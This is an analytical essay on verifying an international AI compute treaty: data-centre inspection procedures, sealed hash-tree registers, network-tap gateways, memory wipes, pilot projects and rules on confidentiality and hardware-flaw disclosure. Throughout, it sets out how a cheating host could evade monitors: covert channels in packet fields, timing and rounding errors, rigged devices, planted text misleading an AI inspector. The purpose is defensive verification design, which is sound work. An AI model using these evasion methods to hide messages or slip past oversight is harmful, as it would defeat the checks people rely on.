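No one has yet written a full procedure for visiting an AI data centre under a treaty, but the older rules provide most of the steps. Suppose inspectors want to confirm the register at a site with 1,000 racks, some of which contain a custom chip that the operator has never sold.

The two sides would first agree on who may come. Vetting protects details that a specialist could recognise at a glance, such as the purpose of an unfamiliar circuit board or the weak point in the cooling system. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the team. New START used the rival's own inspectors but gave the host a say over each one. Under the MIRI draft, both the host and the state that requested a challenge inspection would have to approve the team.

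A host that wanted to cheat could reject anyone competent enough to recognise a replica, or keep rejecting people until it had cleaned up the site. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on a long list of inspectors before any dispute begins. Under the New START *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a host that had accepted an inspector could later have that person removed only for specific reasons, such as a criminal charge, an earlier expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules.

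If the host supplies the inspection equipment, inspectors cannot bring in a hidden recorder or transmitter, which protects the data on the chips and the site's internal network. But the host could rig the equipment, for instance so that it accepts a fake chip as genuine.

Under New START, inspectors could check equipment supplied by the host before relying on it. They used the host's satellite receivers to confirm that they had reached the right missile silo, but first tested them at two places with known coordinates, one chosen by the escorts and the other by an inspector. They then sealed the receivers in a container, which the escorts kept until the team reached the silo. If the host also supplied radiation detectors, the inspecting side could buy or examine one of each model beforehand, partly dismantle the sets kept for inspections, and choose which set to use.

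AI inspectors could test a chip-identity reader in the same way, on a genuine chip and a dummy they brought themselves. But this reader is more complicated than a neutron detector, and partly dismantling it might not reveal a hidden function. Wherever possible, inspectors should use simple tools, such as scales, torches and cameras with no wireless connection.

Hosts should rehearse before the first visit. The IAEA reports that several states have held mock visits, which tested whether staff could open every building on a site, including those under another company's control. The same test would be useful at a data centre with several tenants, because the operator may not have the right to open a customer's locked cage. A rehearsal would also let the host check what visitors can see from the agreed route, and move or cover sensitive items before the visit.

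### Inside the building

When the inspectors arrive, the host would brief them and point out the areas it considers sensitive. Under the chemical convention, the host must also give inspectors a scale map or sketch of all the structures on the site. A data-centre host could show its floor plan and take it back at the end of the visit.

Escorts would then lead the team along a fixed route to the computer halls. The route would hide the guard posts, the power and cooling equipment, and the machines of customers unconnected to the agreement. New START inspectors accepted similarly tight control. Escorts decided how inspectors travelled and where they stood to read a missile's identifier.

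A fixed route could also bypass a room full of undeclared chips. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing the route with the floor plan and the building's outside dimensions, and by asking to look through the door of any room they had not entered. In new data centres, a separate entrance to the AI halls could make inspections easier. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already publishes advice on designing nuclear plants so that inspections are simpler and cheaper.

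Host staff would already have covered the cables at the back of the racks and the boards around the custom chip to protect the wiring plan and the chip's design. The covers could also hide extra chips, or a fast cable to a group that the host had declared separate.

To prevent this, each cover should be too small to hide another chip and should leave the position of every declared chip visible. The host could demonstrate the covers beforehand on a server the inspectors had examined. The inspectors could then measure the covers during the visit, as START I inspectors did with the SS-25. If the host claims that a group has only slow links to the outside, the cables leaving the group must stay uncovered.

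The inspectors would choose a small sample of racks at random, so the contents of the others would stay private. Host staff would open the chosen racks while the inspectors watched without touching anything, which would make it much harder for an inspector to plant a device or copy data.

The weak point is the time between choosing a rack and opening it. Operators may first need to move a customer's job to other machines, and a host could use the delay to replace dummy chips with real ones. Inspectors should wait until they are in the hall to name racks, then either keep those racks in sight or seal them until staff are ready to open them. They also need to see each rack's label and position, so that the host cannot open a more convenient one instead.

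Photographs would help inspectors prove what they found, but could also capture sensitive details in the background. The IAEA describes one site where security staff walked with the inspectors and helped them take pictures that avoided sensitive objects, and the two sides then reviewed the pictures together. The agency sometimes lets the state and the operator keep copies, and either takes the original to Vienna or leaves it at the site under an IAEA seal.

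A dishonest host could object to the picture that showed a violation. If the two sides disagreed about a picture, they could leave the original at the site under both sides' seals, so that neither could alter or delete it unnoticed. A close-up of a chip's identifier against a plain background would cause fewer disputes than a view of the whole aisle.

### On the way out

The host would not want inspectors to take data out or leave a device behind. Some nuclear sites ask for a list of laptop numbers and other equipment before a visit, which the IAEA says speeds up both entry and removal. Data-centre staff could check every item against such a list at the exit, and would notice anything missing or new.

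A host could abuse a right to search inspectors by confiscating evidence, or by reading their notes to find out what they suspected. It would be safer to limit searches to devices and have inspectors record measurements on agreed forms, with a copy for each side. Arms inspectors often have the same protection from searches as diplomats, so an agreement would have to explicitly allow these searches.

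The inspectors would also want to check what the host took out of the building. Under the chemical convention, inspectors can log and film traffic at the exits and look inside departing vehicles under managed access, but they can't search people or private passenger cars. That exception protects staff privacy, but it would leave a serious gap at a data centre because a car could carry dozens of AI chips. The MIRI draft closes this gap for challenge inspections by letting officials inspect people and vehicles that leave in the 24 hours before access.

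Before the inspectors leave, they and the host would write a joint record of anything the host had refused. Allowing refusals lets a host protect a secret without ending the inspection, but a cheating host could also refuse access to the one rack that mattered and accept a sentence of criticism in the report. The two sides should therefore record what the inspectors asked for, why the host refused, what it offered instead and whether that answered the inspectors' question. Several vague refusals in the same hall would then be hard to explain as a coincidence.

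New START reports worked in a similar way. If inspectors or escorts broke the rules and the two sides could not settle the matter on the spot, each could put its version in the report. If the satellite receivers showed the wrong coordinates for a silo, inspectors recorded the discrepancy and carried on. Nobody at the site had to decide whether the other country had cheated, so an argument over one check did not prevent the others.

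### Should sensitive sites have easier visits?

The MIRI draft has few rules for inspectors inside a data centre, but two of its clauses limit their access. The first covers training runs that need approval. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and agree before such a run starts. The technical body's staff may examine the code and data under supervision, with a log of who has seen what. Inspectors may not remove any electronic storage device or data from the site.

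This rule protects the host less than it seems to, because the same article requires the host to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. That body reports to Washington and Beijing. A company that feared theft of its weights would want the body to examine those copies inside the data centre as well.

The second clause lets the technical body treat sites differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how important they are to national security. More sensitive sites could have "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors", more automated checks and stricter security for visits. Scher and colleagues have in mind military and intelligence data centres that exceed the size limit but may have nothing to do with AI.

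They are right to worry that other parties might think this unfair and that the agreement might suffer. The United States and China would oversee the technical body and would probably have many of the sites that qualified for lighter treatment. Smaller countries could have to open commercial data centres to inspectors while the two leading powers kept inspectors out of the buildings where a violation would be easiest to hide.

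Nuclear diplomacy provides a partial answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept IAEA inspections, and countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would raise their costs and expose their commercial secrets. So the United States offered to open its civilian nuclear sites too, except those with direct national security significance. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes this offer as critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty. The leading AI powers could similarly open all their commercial data centres on the same terms as other countries, and agree to a low limit on the number of sites with special rules.

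The most sensitive sites should not necessarily have the fewest visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and accepted inspectors close to important secrets. Both already regarded these weapons as a grave danger. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state's willingness to accept intrusive checks depends partly on how worried it is about AI and how much it distrusts its rivals.

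Because automated monitoring is still unreliable, a military site with fewer inspectors would also be less well verified than a commercial one. The MIRI draft requires chips to be switched off when checks are inadequate, so a military that wanted to keep its AI chips running would probably have to let inspectors in until automated monitoring improves.

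## Can instruments answer the question without showing the data?

Inspectors could already use instruments and cryptography to confirm parts of a host's register without seeing the rest. They cannot yet reliably verify that the chips ran only declared workloads, because the devices needed to do so exist mostly as designs and small pilots.

### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead, but the full reading would also reveal details of the warhead's design. A device called an information barrier takes the reading inside a closed box and shows only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives two examples. CIVET analyses the readings with software that both sides wrote, on simple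 hardware that both can inspect. TRIS uses custom electronics built only to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

The host fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the reading, while the inspecting party fears that the light will turn green regardless of what is in the container.

Designing the box together solves part of the problem, but both sides still need to know that the unit in the room matches the agreed plans. One way to check is for the host to supply several supposedly identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. If the host supplies ten units, two of them rigged, and the inspectors use one and dismantle four, there is an 11 per cent chance that they use a rigged unit and dismantle only honest ones. There is a 67 per cent chance that they dismantle at least one rigged unit and expose the fraud.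 Rigging more than two units would further reduce the host's chance of getting a rigged unit into use undetected.

Inspecting a unit after use is harder, because once it has measured a warhead it may contain the secret, and the host will therefore not let it leave. Inspectors could examine it on site after the host had removed its memory, but removing the memory could also remove the evidence of rigging, which is why the unused twins matter.

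Random choice does not help if experts cannot recognise the flaw even after taking the unit apart. According to *A system overview*, three decades of work to develop electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Checking a workload takes far more computing than comparing one radiation spectrum. The draft therefore proposes that each side's own computer do the same calculation, and that an answer leave the room only if the results agree. The two sides would need to trust only simple shared parts, such as an optical splitter, which uses fused glass fibres to send copies of the same light to two places.

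### Checking a sealed register

A host can let inspectors test its register without handing over the whole list, and this needs no trusted device. The method uses a hash function, a public formula that turns any record into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the record. At a site with 1,000 racks, the check could go as follows:

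1. The host writes a record for each rack, with its position and the type and serial numbers of its chips, and adds a long random number to each record.
2. It hashes every record together with its random number, which produces 1,000 codes.
3. It adds 24 blank entries to make 1,024, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 codes. After nine more rounds, a single code remains. The whole structure is a hash tree, and the last code is its root.
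4. It publishes the root, which is only 32 bytes long.
5. The two sides draw a random sample of racks.
6. For each rack drawn, the host reveals the record, its random number and the ten other codes needed to recalculate the root. If the inspectors get the published root, they know that the host has not changed the record since step 4. They then go to the rack and compare it with the record.

With a sample of 59 racks, the inspectors would read 59 records and leave the other 941 sealed. The host could not rewrite a record after learning which racks the inspectors wanted to see.

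The random number protects the sealed records from guessing. Each time the host opens a record, it also has to reveal the code of the neighbouring one. Without the random number, a rival with the manufacturer's sales records could hash every plausible list of serial numbers until one matched that code. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that a specialised chip could try up to 200 trillion hashes a second, so checking a million lists would take far less than a millisecond. With a random number of 256 binary digits, the rival would have to try each list with about 10^77 possible numbers, which makes the search infeasible. Every rack needs its own number, because otherwise opening one record would expose all the others to guessing.

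The draw in step 5 also has to be fair to both sides. If the host chose the racks, it could avoid the false ones, and if the inspectors chose, they could pick the racks they most wanted to study. Instead, each side can seal a random number in the same way as the register. The two sides then reveal their numbers and combine them, so that neither can control the result.

The method cannot prove that the register is true or complete. A host could leave out a room of chips, and every record it opened would still match the root. Inspectors should therefore choose some racks from the hall floor and ask the host to open the record for each rack's position. This would expose an undeclared rack in the hall, but not one in a building that the inspectors didn't know about. If several states rely on the register, they need to compare roots in case the host has given them different versions.

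The same technique can seal a log of what chips have done. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, simulates a host that declares only inference but slips one training step into each reporting period. After the host has sealed the log entries, the inspectors choose which ones to open. They have about a 46 per cent chance of catching the host in any one period and more than 99.7 per cent over ten. In one run, they caught it in the third period. The testbed uses real cryptography but invented logs, so its results support the sampling method but do not show whether a dishonest host's chips would produce honest logs.

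### What the main instruments reveal

Inspectors need other evidence for anything the host might omit from its records or falsify. The table lists the instruments most proposals rely on.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it could report | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Whether someone has opened a door, casing or cable joint | Intact or broken | Almost nothing |
| Sealed camera | Movement at a door or rack | An alarm; pictures only in a dispute | Layout, guarding, staff routines |
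| Power sensor | Electricity use over time | A total, or whether use stayed within a limit | When jobs run; at fine detail, perhaps features of a model |
| Network tap | Data passing through a cable | Codes that fix the data | Any unencrypted data on the cable |
| Trusted cluster | Whether the host's records match the other evidence | Pass or fail | Code, model weights, user data |

Seals and cameras are the most familiar instruments and reveal the least about workloads. *A system overview* treats seals as a useful extra layer, but doubts that anyone will soon make equipment that a capable state cannot secretly tamper with. It also proposes sensors in the building that would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds and send the inspecting party only an alarm. A camera's pictures could likewise stay on site, in a box sealed by both sides. Only a daily code would leave the site, to prevent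 the host from swapping the recording later.

To use a power sensor's readings, inspectors need to know how much computing a declared job should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a host can claim that a job ran less efficiently than it did. Suppose a host declares that a job kept 1,000 H100 chips busy for a month at 30 per cent of their peak speed, when it could have run at 40 per cent. The host could have finished the job in three-quarters of the month and used the remaining time for something else, with much the same electricity use. Two such months would free enough computing time for the 10^24-operation run that the MIRI draft would ban.

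Rerunning part of the declared job is supposed to close this gap, but Baker and colleagues warn that a host might design code and data specifically to pass partial reruns. They want researchers to develop tests for such fakes. They also see a need for tamper-proof server casings and suitable sensors, which engineers would have to design or find among existing products.

Network taps give more direct evidence. Baker and colleagues consider taps on the links between chips, where the traffic shows a computation in progress. Nobody has yet shown how to use all the traffic inside a cluster to establish that the chips ran only the declared workload. The strongest versions would also need new hardware next to each chip. Taps at the boundary of the data centre would handle much less traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), estimates that these would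 cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, while taps inside it would probably need to be phased in.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues have published the most detailed design for taps at the boundary. Every data cable between the AI chips and the outside world would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", which would hash the data travelling in both directions and send the hashes to the inspecting party. The host would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the host to feed the matching data into a trusted cluster, which would check whether a declared workload could have produced it.

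The aim is to stop a host from secretly exporting the results of an undeclared workload. Hashing alone would not achieve this, because the host could hide messages in things other than the data. For example, computers on a network can freely choose some of the numbers in each packet's address label. If the host used that choice to hide one binary digit per connection, at 1,000 connections a second, it could send out about 10 megabytes a day. It could also hide messages by varying the time between packets.

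One part of the gateway, the "active warden", therefore overwrites these numbers with random ones that the two sides generate together. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The processor that computes the codes raises the same problem as the warhead box. The inspecting party relies on it because it is their own, and the host fears that it will send out more than the codes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host an exact copy of what the inspecting party receives. The host hashes its own copy of the data and checks that the codes match. The host also runs a small relay that sends the codes on at regular intervals, so that their timing cannot carry a message. A second splitter lets the inspecting party check that the relay has not altered them. Each side depends on its own electronics and on the glass splitters, which both can examine.

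The inspecting party might try to guess the data from the codes, as with serial numbers. AI companies often send answers to users one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A typical model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so a single token would be trivial to guess from its code. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover sensible phrases of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

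Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. A site with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, most of it packaging around the tokens. The host would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The inspecting party would store up to 200 petabytes of codes. Sensible packaging and compression could cut both storage totals by several orders of magnitude.

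Inspectors would challenge only a random sample of the codes. If the host had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. A single theft or secret export would be much harder to find. At the highest traffic estimate, a one-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of the year's data, and 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors would need nearly four million challenges for a 95 per cent chance. That is conceivable only with automated checks, such as those in *A system overview*, which would screen millions of workloads a day.

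The largest remaining leak is in the wording of the AI's answers. AI chips add numbers in slightly different orders from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding errors can change which word the model picks. Anyone who reruns a workload therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a host could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method could carry about 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could then send 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A host that hid messages in fake hardware failures could send only about a thousand bits a day, so sending the same model would take millions of years.

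They expect exact reruns to close most of the larger gap. If the host logs its software versions, how it divides work between chips and how many requests it processes together, a checker can repeat the arithmetic in the same order and get an identical answer. DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. An agreement could require something similar, though the host would have to disclose more about its software to the trusted cluster.

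The gateway stops a host from exporting large results, but not from running an undeclared workload. This seriously hinders someone who wants to steal or deploy a secretly trained model. It hinders a state less if the state uses a secret model for research inside the same building and needs only short answers from it. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden incoming messages.

The gateway also works only if data cannot leave by another route, such as a radio transmitter, a signal on the power line or a disk in someone's pocket. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes the same point about taps in general, which work only if they intercept all or almost all communication.

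Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the traffic they expect at a site with 100,000 chips. They argue that the parts are available, since stock exchanges already use taps of this kind and other researchers have run an active warden at 100 gigabits a second. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. That seems reasonable for a working prototype, but it excludes the testing they recommend, in which specialists would attack the design.

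### Checking the evidence on a trusted cluster

Taps and sensors collect evidence, and a trusted cluster examines it. The cluster has to handle the host's most valuable data in readable form, so a leak from it would do more damage than a leak from any other instrument. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open engineering problem.

*A system overview*, also by Cankaya, proposes putting at least three small groups of computers inside the host's data centre, with no connection to any outside network. The host would trust one group, the inspecting party another and a third party the last. All three groups would receive the same data and do the same checks. If their results differed, none would leave and an investigation would begin.

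This arrangement inherently leaks a little information, because a rigged computer could disagree on purpose to reveal one yes-or-no fact about the data to the inspecting party. The draft suggests agreeing on a maximum number of faults, beyond which the host could demand an explanation. It would be sensible to set this limit after a trial period, once both sides know how often equipment that hasn't been rigged fails.

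Rerunning an AI model takes powerful chips, the kind that neither side can fully inspect. The draft's solution is to run the calculation on an untrusted AI chip that isn't given the host's declared answer. A small, simple computer that one side trusts then compares the chip's result with that answer. Without the declared answer, a rigged chip could not fake a match.

Some checks require judgement as well as calculation. If an agreement banned certain uses of AI, for example, someone would have to read the outputs to see whether the host had complied. The draft suggests that an AI system could do this inside the cluster and report only its verdict. In one demonstration, an AI inspector used power, memory and temperature readings to tell training from inference. A dishonest host could plant text to mislead an AI inspector, so its verdicts would be weaker evidence than an exact rerun.

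How many clusters to build is also a difficult choice. If every data centre has its own, the host's data never has to leave the building, but the host has more places to guard. A few shared clusters would be easier to guard, but the host would have to send its secrets to them. A state would probably accept a cluster in every data centre more readily, even if it cost more.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the clusters unnecessary. They let the host show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data it used. *A system overview* cites a system that took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass would normally take less than a second. Because inspectors need only a sample, proofs this slow might be usable for some checks. However, the proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing an AI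 chip's rounding errors inside a proof remains an open problem.

### What the pilots have found

Two small companies are trying to build working versions of these designs. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a pilot that combines network taps with reruns of AI workloads on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has not published results from the complete system but has reported on one component.

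That component is a memory wipe. Taps record what enters and leaves a data centre, but a host could have stored a forbidden model there before anyone installed them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prove that nothing remains. The inspectors send the machine a starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate a long chain of numbers, which fill its memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random positions and allow about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that had kept a forbidden file in place of some numbers would have to recalculate the missing ones. In Amodo's set-up, recalculating one takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor can do only about 40,900 in the time allowed.

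Amodo first tried a basic version on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured speeds on H200 hardware and estimated that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. A one-terabyte disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after about the first 12 gigabytes and averaged only about 160. At that speed, wiping the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. A host that wiped its machines once a month would lose about 0.1 per cent of its computing time if it skipped the disks, and more than 3 per cent if it included them.

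The company also had to correct its first figures, which had left out part of a security requirement. Two limits remain. The host has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, because otherwise it could move a file between them. Up to a gigabyte of drivers and system software would also survive the wipe, which is far too little space for the weights of a leading model but enough for a lot of code.

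In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the start-up Lucid Computing describes a test it is preparing of a whole verification system. The test uses two servers with eight H100 chips each, running real work at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to establish where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. It compares a signed list of jobs with power and network readings and issues a receipt, without keeping a copy of the traffic. To identify the model, it relies on confidential computing, which someone with physical access to a server can defeat.

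The institute writes the test plan and will run the attacks. Lucid does not see the plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results whether or not the system survives. This independence is the most valuable feature of the project, because designers tend to test for the attacks they have already thought of. Within 18 months, Lucid wants to go from untested components to a system that experts have attacked.

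So far it has published targets but no results. One target is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That would be accurate enough to catch gross misuse, but a host that hid a tenth of its computing time could still accumulate enough for a banned run. Lucid Computing itself says that its system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale up from 16 chips to 100,000.

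The surrounding security has progressed more slowly than the algorithms. Lucid reports that a review by Amodo rated four areas "not on track": the security of the computers that rerun workloads, the reporting of results, assurance that the taps are installed correctly, and physical security. Independent testers had not started attacking the rerun system.

### What still needs a person on site

The instruments would reduce what inspectors have to see, but someone still has to install them. A tap on the wrong cable would produce valid codes for irrelevant traffic. Before anyone relies on the codes, people from both sides would have to trace every cable that leaves the AI halls, confirm that each one passes through the gateway, and look for other ways data could leave. This would show inspectors part of the wiring plan. A host could limit what they see by bringing all outside connections to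 one room, away from the racks.

The two sides could guard against devices with extra functions by bringing more units than the site needs and choosing among them at random, as with the warhead boxes. *A system overview* still lists secure installation and a secure power supply for the taps as open questions.

The draft proposes that inspectors then examine a random sample of the optical parts, seals and sensors from time to time, and confirm who made each device. Any part that must be taken apart to be examined properly should be easy to remove, so that inspectors can send it to a laboratory at short notice and fit a replacement. Someone also has to watch who enters the building and what they touch. The draft suggests cameras, sensors or guards for this, and says that a host could insist on inspectors from varied backgrounds who watch one another.

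Repairs could bring the most visits. If each instrument fails once in five years, a site with one sensor on each of 1,000 racks would need about 200 repairs a year, or four a week, and each would bring a technician to an open rack. While an instrument was broken, the host would have to switch off the chips it covered or let an inspector stay beside them, because the host could otherwise use a fault to hide a violation. A site with a dozen gateways at its edge would need two or three repairs a year, none of them near the chips. A host that wants few foreign visitors has good reason to prefer gateways, even though storing and rerunning their traffic would be more work.

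## What happens to the information after the visit?

An inspector's report can stay on file for decades, so the host also needs to know who will read it and what they may do with it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has rules that would keep most of what a data-centre inspector noticed away from a rival government. The MIRI draft would send the technical body's information unfiltered to the US and Chinese governments. A further problem, specific to computers, is that an inspector may discover a flaw in hardware that the inspecting party also uses.

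### From notebook to report

Suppose an inspector finds two fewer chips in a rack than the register lists, and also notices that the site has no spare for an important cooling pump. Under the OPCW's rules, the inspector's report would include the missing chips but not the lack of a spare pump.

The host would know what the team was taking away. Its escorts may watch all the checks and ask for copies of the information gathered, according to NACWC, the Indian authority for the convention. The OPCW (2017) confidentiality policy presumes that anything the team has not listed and copied for the host is irrelevant. If the host considers such information confidential, the team may not take it off the site without the host's consent. But the host cannot veto a finding, because any fact the team still considers relevant after consulting the host goes into the preliminary findings.

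Inspectors are not allowed to record the missing pump. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the treaty, forbids records of anything they learn incidentally that is unrelated to compliance. If a photograph showed the empty place where a spare should be, inspectors could not share it, even with one another. They would have to return it to the host or destroy it under the host's supervision. Inspectors may also have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind, because both can carry traces of a chemical process. At a data centre, the main concern would be data stored in a camera or chip reader.

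At headquarters, the OPCW classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to the damage a leak could cause. Staff, whatever their rank, may read it only if they need it for their work, and the OPCW logs who has opened it and when. The OPCW gives the inspected state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see its files. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires the consent of a second, senior employee, and each copy is numbered. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up there.

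The rules on destruction are looser. Staff must register the destruction of confidential material and have witnesses present, but the policy's section on destruction sets no date for it. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the host specifies otherwise. An AI agreement could set destruction dates according to how long each kind of record is useful. Inspectors need old chip counts to compare with new ones, but they rarely need a photograph of a rack once both sides have accepted the result.

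### What reaches the other government

OPCW staff may not tell any state what they learn about another. States do receive each other's declarations and general reports on verification, since they need some evidence that others are complying. A state that receives confidential information from the OPCW may use it only in connection with its rights and duties under the convention, which would rule out passing a site plan to military planners.

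The IAEA's standard agreement also forbids the agency to pass information to any state, organisation or person. It makes an exception for the Board of Governors and for staff who need the information for their work, but only as far as the agency's task requires. The Board consists of 35 governments, including the United States and China, so a serious finding can legitimately reach a rival. According to the Acronym Institute, the agency began updating its secrecy rules when it introduced the Additional Protocol, because some of the new measures were sensitive.

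Under Article X of the MIRI draft, by contrast, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China, whether it comes from registers, inspections or monitoring devices. Both countries' verification efforts would build on their intelligence services, so the draft openly allows inspection findings to reach those services, which the UN tried to prevent after the UNSCOM affair. Scher and colleagues give a serious reason for allowing this, arguing that neither power is likely to trust a conclusion its own analysts cannot check.

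Other clauses are more protective. The technical body must take precautions with commercial and state secrets, and inspectors on challenge visits may give the Executive Council only information relevant to the agreement. But the Council initially consists of the same two governments, so the information has to be filtered before it reaches the technical body. If an inspector mentioned the missing pump in a report, both governments would learn of it. A company in a third country would be exposed to both governments, but its own government would have no equivalent right to information about American or Chinese sites.

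One remedy would be to let only a small, named group of analysts in each country see the raw evidence, and to bar them from work on military targets or cyber operations. Scher and colleagues mention a rule from intelligence sharing that could support this, under which the recipient needs the source's permission before passing information on. The host could have the right to refuse permission for everything except evidence of a violation.

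Software could also do some of the filtering. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could search a developer's code and experiment logs for forbidden research and report only what is relevant to compliance. Scher notes that automated code reviewers have traditionally looked for bugs and security flaws, so one adapted for inspections might also find the host's vulnerabilities. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what it could report.

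### A flaw in hardware that both sides use

An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might watch staff restart a server and notice that its management controller accepts firmware without properly checking where it came from. If data centres in the United States used the same controller, the inspector would now know something that could help protect or attack machines in both countries, even though nobody had broken the agreement.

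| Whom the inspector tells | Who gains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The host | The host, which can protect its own machines | The host could use the flaw against American sites |
| The manufacturer | Every owner, once a fix exists | The manufacturer may first warn its government or favoured customers |
| The inspector's own government | That government, which can protect its machines and attack the host's | The host stays exposed, and may end inspections if it finds out |
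| Nobody | Anyone who already knows about the flaw | Both sides stay exposed |

The OPCW's rules would give a poor result here. Read literally, they would treat the flaw as incidental information, which the inspector could return to the host but not share with the manufacturer or the American government. The Chinese host could then repair its own controllers and tell no one else about the flaw. These rules work for a secret that belongs only to the host, such as a chemical recipe or the missing pump, but a shared flaw also endangers people outside the inspection.

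### Which existing rules would apply?

Computer-security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the manufacturer about a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. Two voluntary international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111, describe how manufacturers should receive and handle these reports, but they place no duty on an inspector. The organisations that report flaws or coordinate their disclosure set the deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days before publication, and Google's Project Zero allows 90.

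Hardware flaws can take longer to become public. Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about the processor flaw known as Spectre in June 2017, and it became public in January 2018. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in the meantime Intel had warned some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. An inspector who reports a flaw only to the manufacturer therefore lets that company decide which side learns of it first.

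The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence, military or police use. Its 2017 charter applies to federal agencies and covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. A board drawn from several departments and intelligence agencies weighs the benefits of a repair against the value of keeping the flaw secret. According to the charter, disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

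A private American auditor would have no duty under the charter. An inspector employed by a federal agency would probably start the process by reporting the flaw to that agency, and the government might then decide to keep it secret. But the charter recognises that agreements with foreign partners can restrict what the government does with a flaw. Negotiators could use this provision to commit the United States in advance to disclosing any flaw its inspectors find.

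China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, cover both hardware and software. They treat three groups differently:

- **Product providers in China** must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it.
- **Network operators**, which would include a data-centre host, must promptly check and repair flaws in their own systems. The two-day reporting duty does not cover them.
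- **People and organisations that find flaws** are free to choose whether to report them to the government, though the rules encourage it.

The rules also forbid people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. If this applied to inspectors, a Chinese inspector in Virginia could tell the American manufacturer about a flaw but not the American host. The ban appears in an article about publishing flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers a confidential report under a treaty.

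Officials can also put pressure on companies beyond what the written duty requires. In 2021, engineers at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the authorities. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the two-day rule did not clearly apply to the company.

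In the case of the faulty controller, US procedure could allow the US government to keep the flaw secret, while Chinese law could give the Chinese government the details before a fix existed. If an agreement only required inspectors to follow national law, each side would suspect the other of using inspections to collect flaws.

### What could an agreement require?

An inspector who finds a flaw should report it to the host in writing before leaving the site, without testing it further. If the hardware is also in use elsewhere, a joint technical office should inform the manufacturer and a named repair team in each country at the same time. Simultaneous notice would remove the head start that makes secrecy attractive, though either government could still try to exploit the flaw. China would have to exempt these reports from its ban on telling foreigners about flaws, and the United States would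 have to give up the option of keeping the flaw secret.

Both governments would also promise to use the information only for repairs and verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by limiting what states may do with confidential information. To settle later arguments about who knew what and when, the inspector could seal the report with a cryptographic commitment, and the office could record when each recipient opened it.

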